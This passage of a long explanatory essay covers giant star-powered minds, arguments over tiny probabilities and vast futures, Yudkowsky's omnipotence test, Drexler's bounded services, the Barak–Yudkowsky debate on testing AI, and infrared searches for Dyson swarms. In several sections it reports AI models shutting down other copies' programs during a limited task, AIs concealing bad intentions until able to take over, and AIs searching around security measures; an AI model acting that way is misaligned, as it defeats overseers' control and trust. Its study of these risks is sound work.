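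People who work on AI safety often reply that their case doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, because they think the risk from AI is at least several percent. One percent of the present population is 83 million people, and preventing that many deaths would justify a great deal of effort even without counting future generations. A single donor may change the risk by only a billionth, but a single voter also has a tiny chance of changing an election. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and that people can reduce it, but it doesn't help someone who puts the risk at one in 10²⁰ and still wants to prioritize it.

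Another reply is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But if the threshold were one in a million, ten million factories could each ignore a one in ten million chance of killing everybody, even though together they would have a 63 percent chance of doing so. A third possibility is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. The vast numbers would then lose most of their influence on decisions, but a person whose world was already close to the limit would hardly care whether a further trillion happy people lived or died.

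The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits has an unwelcome implication. In their example, someone starts with a guaranteed benefit and is offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning it by 1 percent. Every trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 of them the chance is about one in 500 million. A theory must imply that the final gamble is worth taking, that at some step it is right to refuse an enormous gain to avoid a minuscule extra risk, or that each trade is an improvement although the last position is worse than the first.

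Wei Dai, who had doubted the thermodynamics of Matrioshka brains, suggested a compromise for people who care partly about total happiness and partly about ordinary loyalties. Before learning how big their universe was, they might agree to prioritize total happiness in the universes with the most room for life and loyalties in the rest. He mentioned the idea again in the comments on *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a 2026 repost of Bostrom's figures. A universe with room for only 10⁵⁸ lives might count as one of the smaller universes, where loyalties would take priority.

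These difficulties are a reason not to let the number 10⁵⁸ choose between projects. They give no evidence that the future will be small.

### If only existing people count

Many people would reject Bostrom's second premise, because they care about making people happy but see no loss when someone never exists. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that, on this view, speed matters as well as safety, since people alive today may die before they can benefit.

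He worked out that case in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence whose launch goes well would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom let people wait for safety research to reduce the risk, most of the best delays were under ten years, though some combinations of high risk and slow progress called for much longer. The statistician Olle Häggström, who regards AI as a serious threat to his own chances of reaching 65, was appalled. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls acceleration in present circumstances "abhorrent".

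The two papers don't contradict each other, because their calculations cover different people. The 2026 calculation excludes stars, simulated minds and future generations. Bostrom wrote in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to include the other perspective but might never do so.

Bostrom's 2003 argument would also hold if star-sized minds were impossible. He was counting separate people, who don't have to think as one mind, so signal delay hardly affects his totals. If computers that capture a star's light are impossible too, biological people could still live around the same stars. Even if nobody leaves the Earth, a population of 10 billion for a billion years comes to 10¹⁷ lives, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10 million years. But there would no longer be a case for pursuing a one in 10⁴⁰ chance.

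### The planetary computer in the simulation argument

Bostrom used Bradbury's 10⁴² operations a second again in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, this time for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Simulating the brains of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, for 50 years each at 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain, would take 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. This computer could do that in 15 millionths of a second. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly living in one.

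A planet's mass could reach that speed without breaking the heat limit if it were spread around a star. The same mass in a solid ball the size of Jupiter would have to glow at about 1,400 kelvin to run that fast, even if it erased only one bit per operation at the Landauer limit.

Bostrom offered the figure as a lower bound on what an advanced civilisation could do, but his simulation argument needs much less. A computer 100 billion times slower could simulate all of human history in 17 days. It would draw about one and a half times the power humanity uses today if it ran at the Landauer limit at room temperature, with 1,000 bit erasures per operation. The argument therefore doesn't need a star-sized mind or even a planet-sized computer, although it does require that simulated brains be conscious.

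### Should an AI be safe even with unlimited power?

Yudkowsky proposed a test for AI designs in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a wiki page last updated in 2016. Imagine that the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. Would the result be a catastrophe? His case for asking the question can be set out like this:

1. Nobody can be sure how much an advanced AI will be able to find out or do.
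2. If an AI would cause a catastrophe given unlimited power, only its lack of power keeps people safe.
3. Safety should not depend on a limit that nobody can be sure of.

Therefore designers should treat catastrophe under unlimited power as a fault to correct, even if the AI will never have such power.

Yudkowsky compares this to finding that a rocket's software would crash, and its engines would explode, if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash shows that the software handles some general case wrongly.

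A plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and pause it by hand works only if the programmers can react faster than the gain happens. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI that notices the gain itself and stops until somebody approves. He would also count it as a fault if the AI ever searched for a way around its security measures, even if the search was bound to fail. He treats physical limits as a second line of defence. A designer who has made an AI that doesn't want unauthorised contact with the outside world might still put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

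A star-sized mind is a convenient illustration of the power assumed in the test, but it understates that power because such a mind would still have to obey physics.

Cryptographers know that a standard like this is hard to meet in practice. Shannon proved that a message can be kept secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, but his method needs a secret key as long as the message. Almost everyone uses short keys instead and relies on the eavesdropper's computer being too slow to break them. An AI that passes Yudkowsky's test might likewise be so expensive or so cautious that customers would buy one that fails. Yudkowsky could answer that relying on an opponent's weakness has a poor record, and cite the cryptographic flaws that AI companies have just announced as evidence.

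### Drexler's bounded services

The test is most worrying for an AI with open-ended goals, because such an AI could always use more power. Drexler thinks developers have little reason to build one. His 2019 report describes superintelligence as a growing range of services, each doing a limited job with limited resources and time. A translation system might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any human, but its task would still be to translate text. Improving its translations would focus its computing on that task and give it no reason to acquire more hardware.

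Drexler applies the same idea to AI research. Improving AI involves separate jobs, such as designing chips and testing training methods, and different services could automate them one at a time. Each advance could then speed up later ones, and progress could become very fast without any single machine rewriting itself.

A service that really was bounded should pass Yudkowsky's test, since a translator with unlimited power would finish the translation and stop. But it is difficult to make sure that a service is bounded, because giving it a limited task does not guarantee that it will stick to that task. In Anthropic's experiment with three copies of one model, each copy had the limited job of translating a piece of software, yet some shut down the others' programs.

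Customers may also want something less limited. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems able to act for themselves would outperform those that only give advice. Developers have since put much effort into agents. The evidence is mixed, however, because Drexler had allowed for agents with specific tasks, and the team of agents that wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits his description well. Drexler also warned that criminals could misuse services, that companies and governments using them might seek power themselves, and that somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent.

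### Learning from the systems that exist

Yudkowsky's rocket comparison has a weakness when applied to modern AI. NASA's engineers can find and correct a faulty line of code. A neural network consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote, so its developers cannot look up what it would do with unlimited power. They mostly have to learn about its goals by testing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these tests cannot show whether an AI's goals will stay safe once it could kill everyone. In their supplement, which *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces in its comments, they write that researchers can only experiment safely before that point. They compare such tests to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up if he abuses his position, but as dictator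 of the country he would command the army.

This argument requires an AI strong enough to defeat humanity, which is far weaker than a star-sized mind. The book does end with a superintelligence that uses up stars. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists Matrioshka brains among the technologies behind the story. It says the chapter is partly meant to convey the scale of what people could lose. It adds that how close a superintelligence could get to the limits of physics "doesn't actually matter".

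Yudkowsky also doesn't believe that building a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build one in six months. He thinks we lack the textbook and won't get many attempts to write it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees about the attempts. His post, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, argues that abilities grow continuously and that developers will see many failures of increasing size before any that could kill everyone. In the discussion that followed, he said that Bob would by then have worked as an intern, a manager and the real mayor of a town. He added that Bob could surprise people only if he had hidden his intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes at everything else. Jan Leike,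 who leads alignment research at Anthropic, similarly says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company aims to automate human work, go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

One commenter on Barak's post described a case that would defeat his approach. In it, AIs above some level of ability can reliably conceal bad intentions, and AIs far above that level can take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the clumsy schemers, which might differ in important ways from the skilled ones. Barak's optimism depends on the two levels being close together, or on bad intentions becoming visible early. Experiments on existing models, unlike a thought experiment about omnipotence, can provide some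 evidence about both.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a related proposal, in which each generation of AI helps make a slightly more capable successor trustworthy. No generation would have to solve the whole problem, but errors could accumulate. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of preserving good goals, a chain of 50 would preserve them only about 61 percent of the time. People would need to check the AIs' goals along the way, which would get harder as the AIs improved.

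Yudkowsky's test would still make sense if star-sized minds were impossible, because it does not forecast how powerful an AI will become. Physical limits would make a badly designed AI safe only if they kept it too weak to overpower people, and the limits from heat and signal delay are far too loose to do that.

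## Whether and when such systems could be built: forecasts and searches of the sky

The limits set by heat and signal delay allow machines far more powerful than any that exist, but they can't be used to predict when anyone might build them. Some writers have tried to estimate this from engineering designs, and others from forecasts of what AI could do for industry. Astronomers have looked for signs that extraterrestrial civilizations have already built such machines.

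### Taking Mercury apart

Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics what could be built, without saying when or by whom. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used it to argue that humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would take a great deal of power, so the plan included a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury. It drew on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury.

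Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun radiates that much in 79 minutes, so the plan is to make the swarm pay for its own construction. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers mines and launchers that throw rock into space. Factories there turn the rock into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

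- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that hits them as usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning material into working collectors takes five years.

Under these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

A rough calculation shows why the project would go so fast. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels could power the launch of about 33 kilograms of material a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material would make about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate are enough to surround the Sun. A larger starting array would hardly change the completion date, but increasing the processing time from five years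 to 50 would stretch the project to more than two centuries.

Armstrong and Sandberg say, correctly, that the details are not very important as long as the feedback loop works, but this means almost everything depends on the loop. Their calculation tracks the energy and the collectors, but the mines, launchers and factories would also have to multiply several hundredfold every five years, with no human workers. The paper covers this with two broad assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task. MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014) quotes the paper as making the project conditional on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation". "Improved" understates the automation needed, since the industry would have to copy itself on another planet.

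Living things copy themselves, so self-copying machines are clearly possible in some form. But Armstrong and Sandberg expected such machines and AI only at some point in "the next few millennia", and their estimate of 31 years starts when the machines are ready.

The six hours in the paper's title are even more sensitive to the assumptions. The Sun would take that long to power the launch of fusion rockets towards 760 million galaxies, if each rocket carried a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg thought this weight reasonable partly because an acorn, which weighs about a gram, can grow into an oak that produces more acorns. With a 500-tonne machine, like the one in a detailed design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years.

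They acknowledged that their method shows only whether a machine is compatible with physics, which they considered the easy part. Estimating when or whether anyone could build it, they wrote, is "a far more subtle task".

### Rockets, satellites and designs that nobody built

Exploratory engineering has had some impressive successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

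final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to leave the Earth, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the climb. Burning hydrogen in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start with about 13 times its final mass. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about one kilometre a second, which raises the ratio to about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel would work and gunpowder would not, 41 years before the first rocket reached space.

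In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world through three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator. The first such satellite flew 19 years later. Clarke had the orbit right, though he expected crews to live on board.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Denain and Ho, cites both cases and acknowledges that they were selected. A fair count would also include failures, but these are hard to identify. Exploratory engineering sets no dates, so a design that nobody has built has not failed yet. Such unbuilt designs include the starship Daedalus, which British engineers designed in the 1970s, and Drexler's molecular factories.

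The successes also differ from the Mercury plan in that Tsiolkovsky could calculate the answer to his main question, whether a fuel had enough energy. The Mercury plan's energy needs are easy to meet, but its hardest requirement is an industry that can copy itself without human help, and no equation can show whether that is possible.

### Near-light-speed spacecraft in a year or two

People who expect AI to take over scientific research think the wait would be far shorter than millennia. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster quoted by Epoch AI, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent things much faster than people can. After a year or two of this, she thinks, they would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

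The essay *The future will be weirder than that* reaches a similar conclusion. If humans would need 500 years to invent nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, an AI that works 100 times as fast could do it in about five years. But if a tenth of those 500 years went into experiments and construction that nobody can speed up, the AI would need more than 50 years.

Denain and Ho split Cotra's claim into two halves. They find it quite plausible that automated AI research would soon produce systems far better than human experts. The other half is that a shortage of brilliant researchers is the main thing holding these technologies back. Here they complain that people rarely work out how hard a particular technology is to develop, and they suggest a way to do it:

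1. Choose one technology and define it exactly, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies.
2. State what the AIs are like: how many there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take, or what resources they would need.

It may be impossible to predict what a superintelligence would think of, but Denain and Ho argue that forecasters don't need to. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. The reverse doesn't follow, because cleverer AIs might still succeed if the expert-level ones would fail. Even in that case, the people arguing would know which ability they disagreed about.

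Cotra's claim is also limited, because developing a spacecraft only requires making one that works. A Matrioshka brain would need an industry that could process whole planets, so it could be much further off even if she is right about the first spacecraft.

### Solar panels that repay their energy in days

Denain and Ho knew of only one public attempt at the kind of estimate they wanted, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving with a doctorate in physics. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he asks how long a solar power system would take to produce the energy needed to build another like it. With present methods, the answer is about 1.6 years. This time limits how fast an economy that runs on solar power can keep growing.

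Binder instead designs a system for speed. Most of the material in today's solar panels helps them last 25 years outdoors. His panels are thin films that last one year, because in a fast-growing economy a panel only has to last until it is replaced. With overnight storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Its doubling time is 16 days when the factories and their construction time are included. Across four versions of the design, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month, even with twelve days of transport and waiting at every step in the supply chain.

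Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's present energy use. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and choosing a design without caesium.

The energy supply would allow a doubling time of 16 days at best, but other industries may be slower. Binder used data on American industry to model an economy in which robots and computers replaced all human workers. At its fastest, this economy doubled about every seven months. Making energy free shortened that only to five and a half months, because the supply of machine tools and steel then limited growth. He expects better methods to speed up mining and smelting, but he is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), written for a general audience, gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

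Going from humanity's present energy use to the entire output of the Sun would take 44 doublings. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year, or less than two years at one every 16 days. The first 13 doublings would use up all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The other 31 would require mines and factories in space that nobody has designed in detail, and data on American industry cannot show how fast those would grow.

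Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on a discussion forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, since Binder assumes plentiful robots and an economy that puts growth first. Forethought's summary of the interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, includes his reply that competition makes restraint unstable, presumably because countries that held back would fall behind. Like Moravec's forecast of superminds, this argument holds only as long as the competition lasts.

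### How much room there is on Earth

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* in 2025. The paper gives its estimate in "effective compute", which counts better software as though it were extra hardware.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² times |
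| More efficient chips | 10⁶ times |
| More chips, running on sunlight that reaches the Earth | 10⁵ times |
| More chips still, running on all of the Sun's light | a further 10⁹ times |

Together these come to a factor of 10³², of which 10²³ is available without leaving Earth. If that is even roughly right, AI companies could keep making enormous improvements for a long time before they had any use for a Dyson swarm.

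Software makes the largest and least certain contribution. Forethought guessed how much computing a future model, GPT-6, would use in training, compared this with the computing a human brain does during a lifetime of learning, and got a factor of 10⁵. It then added a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ for better lessons and learning methods than people have. The figure for chips depends on how many bits a calculation has to erase. Forethought assumed about ten, while Scharf and Witkowski estimated 1,000, which would reduce the possible improvement in chips to a factor of around 10⁴. Forethought describes the exercise as a rough research note and warns that progress could slow long before it reached these limits.

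Forethought's researchers expect physical industry to lag behind software. Their paper *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. At first people would do manual work under AI direction, then robot factories would replace them, and finally nanotechnology would replace the robots. The supply of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, but the early stages would be slower.

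### Will people adopt it that fast?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all of this to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. Adoption is usually slow because organisations have to change as well. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

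This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for Mercury, because a new robot factory there would have no old layout to replace and no staff to retrain. Even on Earth, the companies that make AI have adopted it quickly. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

However, somebody would have to pay for the first robot factories and get permission to build them. Binder also mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. A government that restricts a language model is unlikely to ignore machines that copy themselves. Binder thinks that an automated economy could double about once a year even under heavy regulation, but regulation can also ban a technology outright. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt Cotra's forecast of a year or two,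 but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build a Dyson swarm in the next thousand years, because the obstacles would have to last that long.

### What astronomers look for

Other civilisations may have had much longer than ours to build such systems. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that, of the stars in our galaxy that could have planets with complex life, three quarters are older than the Sun. If intelligent species usually surround their stars with machinery, we should be able to see some of it.

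A collector at 300 kelvin glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, while the Sun is brightest at about half a micrometre. If a swarm captures a fraction α of a star's light and sheds all of it as heat, a distant telescope receives

(1 − α) × starlight + α × the glow of an object at the swarm's temperature.

A star partly surrounded by such a system would look slightly dimmer than expected in visible light and much too bright in the infrared. But natural dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. Young stars and galaxies both have plenty of it, so every search has to work out which glow comes from dust.

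The physicist Richard Carrigan published the best-known early search for Dyson spheres in 2009. He examined about 11,000 spectra from IRAS, a satellite that mapped the sky in infrared in 1983, looking for complete or partial spheres with temperatures of 100 to 600 kelvin. He could have detected a complete sphere around a Sun-like star up to about 1,000 light years away, a region with roughly a million such stars. Very few candidates survived his checks, and all were ambiguous.

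### Whole galaxies

A civilisation that had spread through its galaxy would be visible from much further away than one confined to a single star. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies in the catalogue of the infrared satellite WISE. They found none that turned 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. They set weaker limits on galaxies that turned a half or a quarter of it into heat, because ordinary dusty galaxies can look much the same.

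Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, looked for something closer to a galactic overmind. He imagined a civilisation that fills its whole galaxy with artificial dust until no starlight escapes. Each grain would carry a microscopic computer, and artificial intelligences might run on these computers. Because the dust cloud would be as wide as the galaxy, its outer surface would be only about one kelvin warmer than the background radiation of space. Releasing heat at such a low temperature makes an engine as efficient as possible.

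This galaxy would be black to the eye but bright in microwaves. Lacki searched the *Planck* satellite's catalogue of microwave sources, covering about three million galaxies, and found nothing with the right spectrum. He concluded that civilisations on this scale "basically do not exist" in the observable universe, which is more than his data can support. The data rule out completely shrouded galaxies at very low temperatures, but not a civilisation that captures only some of its galaxy's starlight.

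By Lacki's rough figures, about 97 percent of a galaxy's light comes from stars brighter than the Sun. A civilisation could therefore enclose every fainter star, the great majority of stars, and capture only about 3 percent of the light. It would also have good reason to prefer faint stars, because they last far longer.

Two searches in 2026 looked for such small fractions. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang and colleagues set limits of 1.7 to 2.9 percent from about 20,000 nearby galaxies. But in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues point out that these limits compare a typical galaxy's infrared light with the Milky Way's starlight rather than with that galaxy's own. The Huang team also left out every galaxy whose infrared colours resembled those of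 a burst of star formation or a feeding black hole, which might have excluded a galaxy full of Dyson spheres.

Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one from its brightness at up to 24 wavelengths. They tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data and checking whether the model detected them. It could detect a swarm that captured 4 or 5 percent of the light in an old galaxy with little star formation, but in dustier spiral galaxies the swarm had to capture at least 20 percent. The team found no galaxy whose light could be explained only by a swarm.

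The galaxy M77 shows how easily a search could go wrong. When the model allowed for a swarm, the result was one that captured 18 percent of the starlight and almost no hot dust around the black hole, although astronomers know the dust is there. When the team excluded the galaxy's centre, the estimate fell to 10 percent, with an uncertainty so large that the true value could easily be zero.

If a search finds no signal in N galaxies, and would have caught every real one, then with 95 percent confidence the true fraction of galaxies with such a signal is below about 3/N. For 129 galaxies, this limit is 2.3 percent. Curtis and colleagues report a slightly higher limit of 2.6 percent, for swarms that capture a quarter of their galaxy's light, because their method would miss a few.

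### The seven candidates of Project Hephaistos

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched for such systems around individual stars in our own galaxy, combining data from three surveys on about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They found seven that were brighter in the mid-infrared than expected, with no obvious natural cause. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. The extra light would fit swarms at roughly 100 to 275 kelvin that captured 7 to 17 percent of their star's output.

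Young stars often have warm dust around them, so one explanation for the infrared light was that these stars were younger than they looked. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked their masses, sizes and surface gravity, and took spectra of two of them. The stars seemed to be ordinary mature red dwarfs, which made the light harder to explain.

The infrared glow turned out to come from distant dusty galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE's images at these wavelengths have a resolution of only 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy in that position blends into the star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared the exact position of each star with the centre of its infrared glow and looked for faint neighbours in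 other surveys. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then reported observations of two of the stars with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope.

| Candidate | What the follow-up found by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A | A nearby radio source, probably a background galaxy |
| B | A background radio source that matches the infrared glow |
| C | A faint neighbour 3.5 arcseconds away |
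| D | A dusty galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, probably with a feeding black hole |
| E | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away that is rapidly forming stars |
| F | No explanation yet |
| G | A galaxy with a feeding black hole, more than 5 arcseconds away |

Candidate F is not a promising exception, even though Ren and colleagues found no obvious sign of contamination in it. They had found none in D or E either, and the Webb telescope then showed a galaxy beside each.

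Suazo and colleagues thought that background galaxies could explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star is about 12 in a million. Among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, that gives two or three coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light, so the estimate could be too low. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences, though they consider that too high because the search would have rejected many such galaxies for other reasons.

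*Project Hephaistos* was still useful because it made a claim that other astronomers could check, and within about two years they had checked most of it.

### What an empty sky can show

A search that finds nothing limits how common a particular kind of object can be, but it does not explain why the object is rare. Perhaps intelligent species hardly ever arise, die out early, or survive but have no interest in surrounding stars.

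The failure to find Dyson spheres is weak evidence about what our own descendants, or their machines, will do, because nobody knows how common old civilisations are. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views, that old civilisations always fill their galaxies with Dyson spheres and that they never do, and then a search of 100,000 galaxies finds nothing. If an old civilisation arises in one galaxy in 10,000, the search should have found about ten, and the first view is almost certainly wrong. If one arises in only one galaxy in a million, the search had a 90 percent chance of finding nothing even if the first view is true, and the probability of that view falls from 50 percent to 47.5.

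Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the solar system by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. Mercury is still intact, but this is limited evidence that nobody sent such probes, because no human would be here to notice if somebody had dismantled the solar system a billion years ago.

Very fast expansion would also be hard to see in advance. If a civilisation a billion light years away began to spread at 99 percent of the speed of light, we would see no sign of the expansion for the first billion years, and its probes would arrive only about 10 million years after that.

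Some people suggest that we see no signs of other civilisations because they build AI and it destroys them. That would explain why the builders disappear, but an AI that maximised its energy supply would surround stars itself, and its waste heat would look the same as theirs. The explanation works only if such AIs usually stop or break down after destroying their builders. Failing to find this heat is therefore as much evidence against star-consuming AIs being common as it is against star-consuming civilisations being common, and how often either arises is equally uncertain.

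All of these searches also miss anything small. Curtis and colleagues considered an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, one of the nearest galaxies, using their method to examine the Sun's neighbourhood. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. The astronomer could confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years. If every star in the astronomer's field of view had a civilisation with as many solar panels in space as ours, their combined heat would be about 10¹⁷ times too faint to detect. Superintelligences that each fit in a few data centres could be common in the universe, and no telescope search so far would have detected them.

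## Whether these images distort judgement about AI

Some critics think that talk of vast superintelligences, whether or not anyone could build them, makes people worse at judging the AI that companies are developing now.

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski argued this in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He complained that believers in superintelligence come to see every other problem as trivial, that their belief is a religion in disguise, and that they treat intelligence as if it were processor speed. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that companies attract investment by promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, without explaining how it would transform anything. Grba (2025) makes most of these complaints in *Insidious Imaginaries*. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists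 Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that forecasts of a transformed world rest on beliefs about history that nobody can test.

Most of these criticisms are about AI on a much smaller scale and apply to giant minds only by extension. Cegłowski mentions the conquest of the galaxy as one of several odd beliefs that come with the idea of superintelligence, and AI Now is concerned with products that companies hope to sell soon. Fisher and Severini address giant minds more directly, because they discuss Kurzweil's forecast that intelligence will eventually fill the universe.

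### Present harms and distant ones

Cegłowski said that if trillions of future beings depend on AI, it stops being rational to work on malaria, war or anything else. This reasoning reminded him of communism, under which people had to put up with shortages because fixing the world came first. He ended by quoting a warning that contemplating "the infinite instead of fixing the drains" leads to deaths from cholera. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint from 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm.

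Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI as a threat to humanity makes people care less about present problems. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about this threat, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, or how likely and serious the outcomes were.

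The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. The best evidence that they distract people from present harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it, and all the groups in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

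This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about money and working time, because people can rate every danger as serious, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the others. Cegłowski was also worried about a different group, the programmers and billionaires who take the idea seriously. If they multiply a tiny probability by 10⁵⁸ lives, the result will outweigh present problems, however strongly they feel about them.

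For most other people, the greater risk may be that they stop listening to warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They report that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Warnings that open with star-sized minds would probably be even less effective than warnings of extinction.

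### Numbers too large to picture

People also have trouble with the large numbers used to describe giant minds. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), the psychologists David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin asked American adults to mark large numbers on a line that ran from one thousand to one billion. If the line were a metre long, one million would belong a millimetre from the left end. About half the participants placed numbers roughly correctly, but nearly all the others put one million near the middle. They seemed to treat "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced steps.

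People can also understand a number without it affecting how much they care. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold difference in the number of birds hardly affected them. Economists still argue about whether such answers measure value or just goodwill towards birds.

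These results weaken one part of Cegłowski's complaint. If people respond so little to the size of a number, a future of 10⁵⁸ lives will probably not feel much more important to them than one of 10³⁵. The huge totals should most influence people who use them in calculations. But the results also suggest that readers will rarely notice when a number about giant minds is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

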